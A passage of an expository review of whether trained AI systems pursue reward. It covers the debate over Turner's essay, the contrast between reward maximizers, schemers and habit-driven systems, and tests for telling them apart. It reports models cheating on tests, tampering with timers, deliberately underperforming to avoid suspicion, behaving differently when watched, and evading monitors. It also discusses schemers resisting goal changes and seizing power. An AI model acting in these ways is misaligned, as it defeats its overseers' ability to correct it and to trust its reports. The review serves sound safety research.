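Olds's rats illustrate the last entry well. A rat will press a lever to stimulate its own brain, but it won't try to deceive itself into thinking it has many descendants. It pursues a signal, which is not what evolution selected rats for. The simple trained agent is the least convincing entry because, by Hubinger and colleagues' reasoning, it may have no objective at all. AIXI, which plans for reward by design, would be a clearer example.

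A system whose learned objective differs from its base objective is therefore not necessarily a utility maximizer. Its learned objective might be some internal signal, as the rat's is. A designer who trains a system to have reward as its objective has solved the inner alignment problem and created a reward maximizer.

The informal introduction also argued that reward can't be a policy's objective, because a policy can't pursue something it can't access directly. This claim is too strong, because Hibbard's agents pursue hidden states of the world that they never observe directly, and a network that has learned enough about its own training could pursue reward in the same way. The absence of reward from the network's inputs shows only that the network doesn't have to pursue reward.

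### Turner's argument

In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner published the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner admitted to having believed the opposite even while writing a doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning. In the essay, Turner predicts that trained agents will not come to value mainly their reward, and also claims that reward is not a kind of utility function.

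The prediction is about what Turner calls a reward optimizer, an agent that reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. Suppose an AI is trained to put rubbish in a bin by a person who presses a reward button each time it succeeds. While the AI works, its network is probably processing information about the rubbish, the bin and the movements of its arm, and the reward strengthens those computations. Later the AI learns that pressing the button changes its network. Pressing it would make the AI more inclined to do so again, but its training has given it no reason to want that.

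An AI that wants the rubbish in the bin may refuse to press the reward button, because pressing it could change the AI's goals, and the AI judges that change by the goals it has now. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agents keep their utility functions for the same reason.

Turner argues that although training selects for high reward, it needn't produce agents that want reward, because it selects just as strongly for everything that always accompanies the reward. If an AI gets a reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training also selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness but didn't produce people who mainly want it.

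Some algorithms are proven to find the policy with the highest return. Turner points out that an agent trained with one would eventually travel to the other side of the world to take cocaine if it brought enough reward. But the proofs don't apply to an agent that leaves some actions untried, and a real agent that tried everything would soon destroy itself. Similarly, with the robot's three options, a robot that rarely touches the photograph gets better at watering, while one that keeps trying everything drifts towards the photograph.

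The claim that reward isn't a utility function concerns how the numbers affect the agent. Adding 10 to every utility doesn't change how the agent ranks lotteries. Adding 10 to every reward in the update rule can change what the agent learns. If the robot first does nothing and the image isn't green, the original reward is 0 and the robot doesn't change. With 10 added, the probability that it will do nothing again rises from a third to more than 99.9%. Turner concludes that a designer should choose rewards for how they will change the agent, not to state how good each outcome is.

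This seems right about a single step. But the extra 10 cancels out when averaged over all three options, and the average step still points towards higher expected reward. So it is still reasonable to call expected reward the objective of the training process, as Hubinger and colleagues do. Turner's claim also doesn't conflict with Bowling and colleagues' theorems, which are about which preferences rewards can represent, not what rewards do to a network.

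In November 2022 Turner withdrew the essay's statement that reward always reinforces the computations that came before it, and in September 2023 he added a note limiting the argument to policy-gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the world. He had already acknowledged in the original that he expected intelligent agents to have some weaker desires concerning reward, and that he thought some people care about reward for its own sake.

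Turner thinks most people would choose the pleasure of pizza with no pizza over pizza with no pleasure, unless they were very hungry. This concession is awkward for the argument because the choice is nearly the test that defines a reward optimizer. Turner responds that pleasure and the brain's reward signal are probably not the same thing. That may be true, but it makes people less useful as evidence for either side.

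### What the critics disputed

Chris van Merwijk, who had co-written *Risks from Learned Optimization*, thought the basic point was already in that paper. One of the main risks it describes is that a network might understand its training well enough to perform well while keeping a different goal. Van Merwijk argued that this makes sense only if training reinforces the computations that produced the good performance, regardless of their goal. On this view, whether to call the reward an "objective" is a question of terminology. Turner partly accepted this but said that people who called the point obvious went on to make the mistake. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, thought Turner had stated the case far too strongly and overestimated how many people had been making the mistake.

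The dispute is only partly about words. Suppose a text-writing program gets a reward for every letter "e" it produces. We could call it a reward maximizer or an "e" maximizer, and its output would be the same. If someone then changes the counter to count "z" instead and tells the program, it will switch to "z" if its goal is reward but not if its goal is to produce the letter "e".

A more substantial objection is that an agent that plans may learn a reward model, which predicts how much reward a situation will bring, and choose the plan with the highest prediction. Such an agent does aim at predicted reward. *AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022) argues that capable agents will work this way, and contrasts them with the older picture of an agent built around a fixed utility function. The essay openly uses "reward" and "utility" interchangeably, with some justification. At any one moment,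 an agent that applies its reward model to predicted states of the world behaves like a utility maximizer. But another part of the agent keeps correcting the model to match the rewards it actually receives, so over time the agent may behave more like a reward maximizer.

Suppose the robot learned its reward model before there was a photograph. It predicts a reward of 0.9 for watering but only 0.2 for hanging the photograph, because its model learned to score living plants, so it waters. Now suppose it sometimes hangs the photograph anyway, gets a reward of 1 each time, and moves its prediction halfway towards that reward. The prediction rises to 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and then 0.95, so after the fourth photograph the robot prefers hanging photographs to watering.

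A robot that foresaw this could refuse to try the photograph. Jacob Cannell, commenting on Turner's essay, found this strange. He argued that an agent able to predict how rewards will change it should also be able to predict the rewards themselves, and that a sensible planning agent would seek them. Turner replied that people noticed that vices are habit-forming, and avoided them for that reason, long before they knew that brains have reward circuits. Turner's reply works for an agent that already cares about something other than reward, but Cannell's point is stronger for an agent that chooses its plans by predicted reward, since it has no other standard for rejecting the photograph.

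Paul Christiano, who also works on alignment, raised the most serious objection. Once a system understands the world well, it will tend to get more reward by doing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. Gradient descent, the usual method for adjusting a network's parameters, should then favour reward-seeking. An agent that cared about the task could do equally well only if the reward matched the task perfectly, which Christiano called an extremely strong condition. Lukas Finnveden gave the example of an AI trained on human ratings. If it can almost always get slightly better ratings by working out what the rater will like, training will keep pushing it to do so.

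For instance, a rater might score the robot's plant by how healthy it looks. Wiping the leaves before each inspection or turning the brown side to the wall then earns a little more than watering alone. The robot could learn each trick as a separate habit. But a robot that predicts what the rater will reward can discover all of these tricks, along with others it has never tried. Its advantage over a robot with separate habits grows with the number of ways the rating differs from the plant's actual health.

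Steve Byrnes, who studies how the brain learns, replied that the outcome depends on what happens first. Early in training, reward and task completion may go together so closely that the agent comes to want either or both. If it comes to want mainly task completion, and then becomes clever enough to understand its situation, it may choose not to explore the actions that would teach it to want reward. Other parts of the training method can also favour a policy that earns slightly less reward. Byrnes preferred a weaker claim than Turner's, that the agent won't necessarily try to maximize reward. Christiano also thought humans were weak evidence for Turner's view, because much in the human brain seems to do something other than search for high-reward behaviour.

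The softer claim is easier to defend. The policy-gradient rule neither guarantees nor prevents an agent that wants reward, and Christiano's argument gives a reason to expect one when the system is well informed and the reward is an imperfect measure. But both sides recognized that, during training, the network described as a risk in van Merwijk's paper could make the same choices as a system that wants reward for its own sake. It would pursue reward to serve some other goal, because a high reward keeps training from changing it.

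## What each kind of objective predicts about a misaligned system

Suppose a company trains an AI to write software. For each task, the reward is the number of tests the program passes plus a score from another model that reads the code. Three very different systems could come out of this training with equally high rewards:

- A reward maximizer that wants a high reward on the task in front of it.
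- A utility maximizer that wants as many paperclips as possible to exist in the long run. It writes good code because the company would otherwise retrain or replace it.
- A system of habits with no overall goal. It has learned to satisfy the tests in some settings and the other model in others.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) explains why training could produce a system that aims at reward, a paperclip maximizer, or a system driven by habits. Training strengthens whatever parts of a system lead to highly rewarded behaviour, and earning high reward gives the system more influence later. A system that aims at reward therefore gains influence. The paperclip maximizer earns reward in order to gain influence, which it would use to make more paperclips. The habits together earn the same reward without aiming at reward or influence.

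Researchers call an AI a "schemer" if it does well in training as a way to gain power later. The paperclip maximizer is a schemer, but not every utility maximizer is. For example, one whose only goal is for this afternoon's program to work would have no use for power next year.

Training is less likely to produce a system that acts from habits if the tasks vary a lot. When the system has no habit that suits a new task but knows what would earn reward, training will strengthen a more general motive instead. If the company scores every task in the same few ways, a few habits may be enough.

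### Five situations

| Situation | Reward maximizer | Paperclip maximizer | System of habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can alter its reward unseen | Alters it | Alters it only if that helps it avoid retraining or gain power | Alters it only if a habit, such as editing tests, happens to apply |
| Training ends | Unclear; may act as if training continues | Keeps its goal and may pursue it more openly | Carries on as before in familiar tasks |
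| Someone offers it reward for good behaviour | Behaves well wherever it expects a check | Cooperates while that serves its goal | Responds only if it has learned to |
| Someone is about to change its goal | Doesn't mind, unless the change costs it reward on this task | Tries to prevent the change, perhaps by hiding its goal | Has no overall goal to protect |
| More money or computers are on offer | Takes what would raise or secure its reward on this task | Takes them, because they help it make paperclips | Uses them only if its habits involve doing so |

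These are pure cases, and real systems will probably be mixtures. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that even a little long-term ambition could make a reward maximizer more dangerous. Such a system might leave a security hole in the company's software for later use if doing so barely reduced its reward on the current task.

A reward maximizer's behaviour also depends on which number it tries to maximize. If it tries to maximize the number in the company's log files, it may edit the logs. Training doesn't reinforce this edit, because the edit doesn't change the number that the learning algorithm uses. A system that tries to maximize the algorithm's number would overwrite that number if it could, even if its program failed every test and the logs showed a low score.

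The reward maximizer is hardest to predict after training, when there is no reward left to get. It might always act on the chance that training is still going on. Training somewhat favors this policy, because a system that stops pursuing reward whenever it thinks training is over will sometimes be wrong and lose reward. But this pressure is weak if no situation in training looks as much like real use as real use itself does. Without this policy, the system would act on its other motives, which could be better or worse.

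### The paperclip maximizer and its counter

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the paperclip maximizer famous as an example of how a trivial goal could lead to disaster. Like Omohundro's chess robot, the maximizer has reasons to take resources from people and stop them from switching it off.

This argument assumes that the agent's goal is about the world. Suppose the agent wants to make paperclips and runs a factory with a counter that shows how many it has made. Reprogramming the counter to show a billion would gain it nothing, just as the chess robot that wants real wins gains nothing by changing its register. A false count might even do damage, because the agent needs an accurate one to know how much wire to order. It would falsify the count only to mislead someone else, such as an owner thinking of closing the factory.

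An agent that wanted a paperclip counter to show a high number would reprogram the counter right away. It would then have no use for wire, although it might still want to protect the counter. Like an agent that wanted paperclips, it might seize a steelworks, but it would use the steel to build a vault to protect the counter instead of making paperclips.

A goal about the world isn't necessarily dangerous. In the 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith contrasts maximizing paperclips across all time and space with making between three and five paperclips before 5 p.m. today. An agent with the second goal can easily get more than 99% of the possible utility without harming anyone. But a modest goal can still lead a very capable agent to take more resources than it needs. An AI that wants to solve one mathematics problem correctly might use enormous computing power to check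 its answer repeatedly.

The danger comes from goals with no limit in time, place or quantity. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Adam Bales, 2023) gives the example of an agent that gets 1 unit of utility for every chess game won. This goal doesn't limit where or when the games happen, or how many the agent tries to win.

### Why wanting reward is not harmless

A reward maximizer may try to seize and guard whatever supplies its reward, as Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argued. How far it would go depends largely on the period over which it maximizes reward. Researchers usually picture a system that maximizes reward only within its current episode, meaning the set of actions that share a reward.

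Carlsmith imagines that any seizure of power would take at least six months. If a reward maximizer's episodes are shorter than that and it cares about nothing beyond them, it has no reason to attempt one. If it discovered other AIs planning a takeover and could earn reward by reporting them, it would. It would also report a copy of itself, because it gains nothing from the copy's reward.

This limit would make a reward maximizer much safer, but it may not hold. Companies want AI systems that can do long projects, and the longest projects may need long episodes. A company might also correct old rewards. The system could then aim to prevent anyone from ever editing its recorded reward in a database, which would give it a reason to hold power indefinitely.

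The system may also want reward beyond its own episode. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (2026) points out that the text AIs are trained on usually refers to an AI by its model name, as though all its copies were one individual. A system that thinks of itself this way might want reward for every copy. It would be a schemer for most practical purposes, since it would have a reason to stay in use and cooperate with its copies.

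Training can work against the goal of getting reward for all of a system's copies, but only if episodes affect each other. For example, a company might reward a system in a separate episode for confessing how it cheated on an earlier task. A system that cares only about the current episode confesses, but one that cares about all its copies might give up the reward and keep quiet so that the company doesn't fix the loophole. Training then pushes the second system either to care only about the current episode or to confess for now so that it can keep its wider goal.

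The essay tentatively estimates a 55% chance that reward maximizers in the near future will care only about the current episode, a 25% chance that they will care about later episodes and hide this to protect that goal, and a 20% chance that they will care about later episodes without protecting the goal. These numbers are guesses, but they suggest that nobody should rely on reward maximizers caring only about the current episode.

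Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) discusses several other dangers, including one that arises because reward takes almost no resources to provide. A company could promise a reward maximizer reward in return for good behaviour, but anyone else who might later control the reward could make the same promise, including another AI that is trying to take over.

A system that has wanted reward throughout training may also change its motives if it discovers that no one is rewarding it any more and reflects on what to pursue instead. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) acknowledges that the behavioral selection model leaves out this kind of reflection, although it could be very important.

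A reward maximizer can do serious damage without seizing control of anything. If a company asks it for research on AI safety, it will try to produce whatever the company's checks reward, and flaws in such research can be hard to detect. Redwood Research expects this kind of superficially impressive work to be a major danger in the near term. Carlsmith compares it to bug-filled software that impresses a supervisor who can't program. A schemer's work might be more like software that secretly embezzles the company's money.

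### Does having a utility function predict anything?

It is tempting to say that the paperclip maximizer has a utility function and the system of habits doesn't. But we can easily construct one for the habits. Everitt and colleagues do this for any policy π by scoring each step of a history separately:

u(h) = 1 if the latest action in h is the one π would choose, and 0 otherwise

An agent that follows policy π scores 1 at every step. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, its total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If it departs from π only at the first step, its total is 9. No policy can score more than 10, so π maximizes utility whatever π is, even if it makes a robot spin in circles forever. Dewey's construction, which scores whole histories, has the same effect.

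Even an agent that pays to trade in a circle can fit a utility function. In Bales's example, the agent pays a penny each time to trade an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple. It might prefer a banana at the first trade, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third. These preferences fit a utility function because getting the same fruit at a different trade counts as a different outcome.

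So we learn nothing about a system's behaviour from knowing only that it maximizes some utility function. The reward maximizer, the paperclip maximizer and the system of habits all maximize one, but they act differently in all five situations.

The claim that an agent maximizes a utility function becomes informative if we restrict what utility can depend on. Suppose an agent's utility depends only on how many paperclips exist at the end of the year. It should then be indifferent between two plans that lead to the same number of paperclips, even if a paperclip counter would show a different number under each plan. If the agent spends effort falsifying a counter that nobody else reads, this hypothesis about its utility is probably wrong. We also need to restrict its beliefs, because an agent that thought the counter created paperclips would falsify it too.

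A commenter on *What are we assuming about utility functions?* tried to find a restriction that would fit every sensible agent, and found a problem with each attempt:

- Utility functions must be simple. But human values are complicated.
- They must be about the state of the world. But people care about history too, and would prevent past suffering if they could.
- They must make sense to a human. But an AI might work out what octopuses value and pursue that.

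These are good objections to a universal rule, but to predict what one system will do, we only need a restriction that fits that system. We can test a proposed restriction against the system's behaviour.

### The argument from exploitation

Some researchers have argued that sufficiently capable AI systems will have to maximize expected utility. The argument goes back to Omohundro and Yudkowsky, and Bales reconstructs it in roughly this form:

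1. If an agent violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, someone can offer it a series of trades that leaves it certain to lose.
2. Developers, competition and AI systems themselves will all work to make AI more capable, and an agent that accepts such trades is less capable. Advanced AI will therefore not accept them.
3. Advanced AI will therefore satisfy the axioms, and behave as if it maximizes expected utility.

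Bales rejects the first premise because no one has found such a series of trades for the continuity axiom. An agent that violates this axiom might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of a terrible outcome, and also to avoid a 0.1% risk or a risk a million times smaller. That may be foolish, but it doesn't guarantee a loss. Elliott Thornley has argued that the argument also fails for completeness, but Bales suspects it succeeds for that axiom.

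The second premise is also doubtful. Suppose three directors of a company vote on plans X, Y and Z. Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. The board's majority preferences are circular, yet many successful companies decide by majority vote. An agent loses something through circular preferences only if someone discovers them, wants to exploit them and has the right things to trade. Satisfying the axioms also wouldn't protect the agent from fraud or threats, and the computing power needed to satisfy them might be more useful elsewhere.

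An agent with circular preferences might not want to build a successor without them. Say it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. To break the circle, the successor would have to lose one of these preferences. If the successor preferred A to C, for example, it might pay to swap C for A. Its maker, which prefers C to A, would regard that as paying to make things worse.

*What are we assuming about utility functions?* offers a partial reply, though it is not responding to Bales. The pressure to maximise expected utility may grow with capability, so a human-level AI might fit the theory only loosely, as people do, while a much more capable one would fit it closely. One of the essay's readers thought the argument should rest on different theorems. Dutch book theorems, for example, show that someone whose betting odds break the laws of probability can lose money whatever happens. Wald's complete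 class theorem shows, roughly, that the only decision rules worth considering are those that act on some set of probabilities.

These theorems don't rely on the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. But they assume that outcomes already have numerical values, such as amounts of money, so they are better evidence that a capable agent will use probabilities than that it will have a utility function.

Bales accepts the weaker conclusion that pressure to avoid exploitation will probably push AI systems some way towards maximizing expected utility, especially in situations they often meet and where someone is likely to take advantage of them. This seems right, and it is a reason to doubt that a very capable system would consist only of unconnected habits. But this pressure doesn't make a paperclip maximizer more likely than a reward maximizer, since neither would pay for a series of trades that left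 it back where it started.

### What a perfect reward function would secure

Suppose the company found a perfect reward function, which always gave the most reward to the behaviour it wanted. The reward maximizer would behave as the company wanted as long as it had no other way to get reward. It would also adapt quickly to any improvement in the scoring, because it would only need to learn what now earned reward. The system of habits would learn good habits for the training tasks, and might or might not behave well elsewhere.

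The paperclip maximizer would earn full reward under the perfect function, just as it did under the flawed one, so better scoring does not by itself remove a competent schemer. It does help the company's intended goal survive training, because it removes the disadvantage that Paul Christiano saw for systems that care about the task itself, but it would not give those systems an advantage over the schemer.

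Good scoring could even give a system a long-term goal. *Two concepts of an episode*, another part of Carlsmith's report, describes a hypothetical company that rewards an AI for actions that seem likely to increase the company's profits over many years. The AI might come to want the rewards. But if the company judges the actions well enough, the AI might get the most reward by wanting long-term profit, a goal about the world that extends far beyond any episode.

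### Telling the systems apart

Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) points out that seeking the grader's approval and pursuing the intended goal look the same whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so a useful test has to create a case where the two lead to different behaviour.

Carlsmith describes an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer a system a high reward, or control of its own reward on an isolated computer, for doing something harmful or dishonest in a controlled setting. A reward maximizer should accept, even if it knows that the developers will retrain it afterwards. A schemer will probably refuse, because accepting would lose it the chance of gaining power later. Developers also don't know what to offer a schemer. They could give it computers to use as it liked, but a schemer that wants paperclips might not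 be interested in simulated ones.

The main difficulty is getting the system to believe the offer, especially if its developers have tried to trick it before. Refusing the offer is poor evidence of good motives. Redwood Research describes an "influence-seeker", which wants to remain in use for its own sake. It would give up reward to avoid being replaced, so it would refuse the offer just as a schemer would.

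*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* describes a way to measure reward-seeking that doesn't require the system to accept a deal. Researchers train two copies of a model on documents that imply opposite things about the grader, then give both copies the same task. One set of documents might imply that users prefer one way of writing a loop in a program and the grader prefers another, while the other set reverses these preferences. The more closely each copy follows what it believes the grader prefers, the more the model seeks reward.

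A schemer might also follow the grader, since doing well in training serves its goal, so the two tests work best together. Both a reward maximizer and a schemer should follow the grader, but only the reward maximizer should accept the offer. A system of habits should mostly ignore what it has read about the grader, unless pleasing graders is one of its habits. But a system that wanted to help users would also ignore the grader, so the tests might not distinguish good motives from habits.

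Developers also have to be careful about how they use the results. If they retrain every system that accepts an honest offer until one refuses, they may get a system with better motives. But they may instead get a reward maximizer that no longer believes such offers, or a schemer that would never have accepted one.

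## What trained language models appear to pursue

Developers train real language models in much the same way as the imaginary company trained its code-writing AI. A model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, and then usually learns to imitate examples of good answers. By that point it has read a great deal about AI, tests and graders, although nobody has yet rewarded it for anything. Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks that a developer gives it, and a reward function scores the attempts (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*).

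Some scores come from a reward model, a second network trained to predict how people would rate an answer. Others come from a mechanical check, such as running a program's tests or verifying a proof. In *What is RLVR?*, Kyars calls training on such checks reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Researchers use the term "grader" for whatever produces the score.

During training, the reward usually changes the network but is not part of its input, as with the plant-keeping robot and its three parameters. Once people are using the finished model, there is usually no reward.

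*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a harmless example at OpenAI. One reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so the AI that OpenAI trained with it learned to mention them. OpenAI used such answers to train further models, and several models kept bringing up creatures. Reward caused this habit, but a model could have picked it up without knowing about the reward or wanting it.

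### Cheating and wanting a reward

Meinke (2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*. Reward hacking means taking actions that earn a high reward but that the designers didn't intend. Reward-seeking means working out what would earn a high reward and acting on the answer. Meinke's four examples show that a model can do either without the other. Reward hacking therefore doesn't prove that a model wants reward, although people often treat it as proof.

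| | Reasons about what would earn reward | Doesn't reason about reward |
|---|---|---|
| Acts in an unintended way | Fakes a test result after concluding that this will score higher | A boat in a racing game spins in circles for points |
| Acts as intended | Could fake the result, but expects a grader to catch it | Solves the task without thinking about the score |

The best-known evidence of reward hacking in language models comes from *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) by METR, an organization that independently tests AI models. It focuses on OpenAI's model o3. An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one large set of software tasks. On a second set, where it could read the whole scoring program, it cheated more than 43 times as often, and on one of those tasks it cheated in every run. In one example, o3 was supposed to write a fast program, but it instead found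 the correct answer that the scoring system had already computed and interfered with the timer.

o3 often knew that this was not what anyone wanted. After it had produced that plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Telling it to behave hardly helped either. On another task, according to the figures that MIRI reproduces, o3 cheated in 80% of runs with the original instructions and in 95% when METR asked it to use only methods the designer probably intended. With 20 runs for each version, that is 16 against 19, so the increase may be chance. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with real research, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 runs.

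METR notes in a footnote that o3 received no reward for its scores on these tests, so the cheating does not by itself show that o3 was pursuing a high reward by any means. METR's explanation is that o3 learned to cheat in training, where cheating did earn reward, and carried the behaviour over to tests that looked similar. Either a system of habits or a reward maximizer that always acts on the chance that it is still in training would behave this way. METR also suggests that a model might treat some tasks as a game in which finding a loophole is part of the challenge.

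In a set of programming tasks, METR observed that o3 often assumed it had access to the answers and wrote code to read them, though there were no answers to read. This fits the habit explanation especially well, although o3 could instead have wanted reward and been mistaken about the files. METR's human testers earned money for high scores, but METR knows of only one who cheated in the way the models did. Wanting a high score is therefore neither necessary for cheating nor enough to produce it.

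Training that rewards cheating can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues investigated whether language models would tamper with their own reward. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied the wider effects of reward hacking in 2025 and, according to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found that training on open reward hacking made models misbehave more in situations unlike those in training.

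What a model learns from reward depends partly on the instructions it is given during training. In a method called inoculation prompting, developers tell the model that a behaviour they would otherwise forbid, such as cheating, is acceptable. Cheating then no longer violates the model's instructions, and the model misbehaves less in other situations, although some bad effects can remain. The same action can earn the same reward with or without this instruction, yet the models learn different things from it. This is hard to explain if models learn from reward only to want more of it.

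### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A more direct test trains two copies of a model on documents that make opposite claims about what the grader and other people want. Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI systems, ran it with OpenAI. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* counts a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and lets its beliefs about the grader guide what it does. This definition is broader than reward maximization because it includes a model that pleases graders to protect some other goal.

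The documents were thousands of invented news articles, company memos and training manuals that treated the grader's preference as an established fact. The researchers didn't tell the model the preference directly because a capable model may recognize that as a test. GPT-5.5, for example, took a stated conflict between grader and user to be a trap and wrote its code in the user's style. Another model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. The documents described only what people and graders preferred, never how AI models behaved, so that the model couldn't just copy an example.

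The researchers gave someone else the opposite preference so that the model would have to choose whose preference to follow. An early attempt without an explicit conflict had failed. They had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European law required a certain coding style. The model inferred that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model whose goal is to help users might copy a grader's preference on the assumption that users share it.

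To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the test identified the right target for all three copies. On three other sets of tasks, it identified the right target for two, but the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers blame that copy's training, since the original model already leaned towards the grader and the copy had learned its new aim less thoroughly than the others.

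They then tested four checkpoints (saved versions) of o3 from different points in its reinforcement learning. OpenAI had trained these for capability, without safety training. They retrained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding styles, six pairs of parties and two directions of disagreement. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, copies of later checkpoints sided with the grader more. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as users against European law, showed little or no change. If later checkpoints were just better at absorbing documents in general, all the conflicts should have shown a similar rise.

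Coding style is trivial, so the researchers also tried honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set implied the reverse. The model broke its promise in these percentages of runs:

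| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The odds of a broken promise were higher under the first belief than under the second, by a factor of about two for the early checkpoint and nearly 70 for the late one. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

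The 87% was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it had read any of the documents. Learning that the grader rewards finishing therefore changed little, probably because the checkpoint already assumed that graders care about finished tasks. Learning that the grader rewards honesty changed its behavior a great deal, but the resulting honesty is not very reassuring because it seems to depend on what the checkpoint believes the grader rewards.

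These results are the best available evidence for reward-seeking, and in some runs the model's written reasoning explicitly took into account what the grader would do. But they don't show which goal the model ultimately pursues, since a schemer would follow the grader too. The evidence of an increase during training comes from one run of one model, and most of the tasks were short.

A further experiment tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat by editing the tests for their code. It measured how far each model's choice of coding style moved towards the grader's preference, averaged over three opposing parties. For gpt-oss-120b, the shift grew from 33 percentage points before the cheating training to 86 after it. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, it grew from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the training had apparently taught these models something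 broader than test editing, though how much broader depended on the model.

On December 4, 2026, the LessWrong user vigji (2026) published *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, an attempt to repeat the main finding with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have released versions from before and after RLVR. The effect did not appear, and the post answers the title's question with "No". This weakens the case that RLVR generally produces reward-seekers, but it doesn't show that o3's result was wrong. Olmo 3 is new to this method, and the original researchers had warned that they needed many attempts to get their documents to work, and that with a new model they couldn't tell a real absence of reward-seeking from a badly tuned test.

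### Signs of the grader in ordinary training

The belief test gives models artificial beliefs. Developers also find models thinking about graders without any such intervention, and report it in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* collects several examples:

- Early in its training, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and adapted its answers to suit.
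- In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even where its instructions and written reasoning didn't mention one.
- A preview version of Claude Mythos got hold of a task's correct answers without permission, then handed in a deliberately imperfect solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.
- METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

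The Mythos example does not fit a pure reward maximizer well, at least if the score was the only reward, because the model gave up part of its score to avoid attention. It may have been avoiding a penalty for being noticed, or avoiding scrutiny for another reason.

Anthropic's researchers went further with Claude Fable 5 by intervening inside the model. Internally, Fable 5 represented training tasks that were easy to cheat on differently from those that were hard to cheat on, and the difference grew during training. When the researchers suppressed its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. So the model was using information about the grader to score well. It may have done so without pursuing reward for its own sake, just as a student may use knowledge of an examiner's habits to get good marks without caring about the marks themselves.

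A small experiment from November 2026 suggests that newer models also behave differently when told they are being evaluated. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line that said the task was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". The line reduced Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

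The 34% rate rules out the explanation that Fable 5.2 had no inclination to cheat, because the rate would then have been low in both conditions. The result still fits several motives. Fable 5.2 might have been pursuing a good score and expected this benchmark to penalize cheating. It might have been hiding something from its testers. Or it might have taken the line as a hint about which kind of solution people wanted. peralice calls the work, which took only a few days, very tentative. The low rates on other tasks were also partly misleading, because Fable 5.2 sometimes gave false descriptions of its solutions.

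### Does training select for reward-seeking?

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research wrote *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* partly to show that reward maximizers, schemers and systems of habits can all behave in ways that training rewards. The argument from selection therefore supports all three predictions, and choosing between them requires other considerations.

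Redwood Research proposes two reasons to expect trained models to seek reward. Wanting reward is a simple goal, and it requires no extra reasoning to get from the goal to the rewarded behaviour. A paperclip maximizer, by contrast, has to remember at every task that a good score protects its future influence, which will eventually lead to more paperclips. Related goals, such as wanting to remain in use, share both advantages, so these reasons don't favour reward itself over those goals.

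Kevin Baum analyses the incentives in training that pays for finished work and punishes detected rule-breaking. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that such training can favour treating safety rules as obstacles instead of as evidence about what their authors want. Some invented numbers make the argument concrete. Suppose a finished task earns 1, and a violation that the monitor detects costs 2. A model that respects the rules finishes half of its tasks, while one that breaks them finishes 90%. If the monitor detects a share d of violations, the two expected rewards are

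Respecting the rules: 0.5

Breaking the rules: 0.9 − 2d

Breaking the rules yields more reward than respecting them whenever the detection rate d is below 0.2. If the monitor starts by detecting 30% of violations, respecting the rules yields 0.5 and breaking them yields 0.3. But if the model learns to hide its violations and detection falls to 10%, breaking them yields 0.7. In that case, more training makes the model less safe. Baum adds that a model that can recognize safety training may learn to respect the rules only during that training.

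Dewey's value learners would do what Baum wants, since they treat what people tell them as evidence about a goal. Baum's argument gives a reason to expect ordinary training to push in the other direction. But the argument is about behaviour, and a system of habits could learn to evade a monitor through many small adjustments without forming a view about reward.

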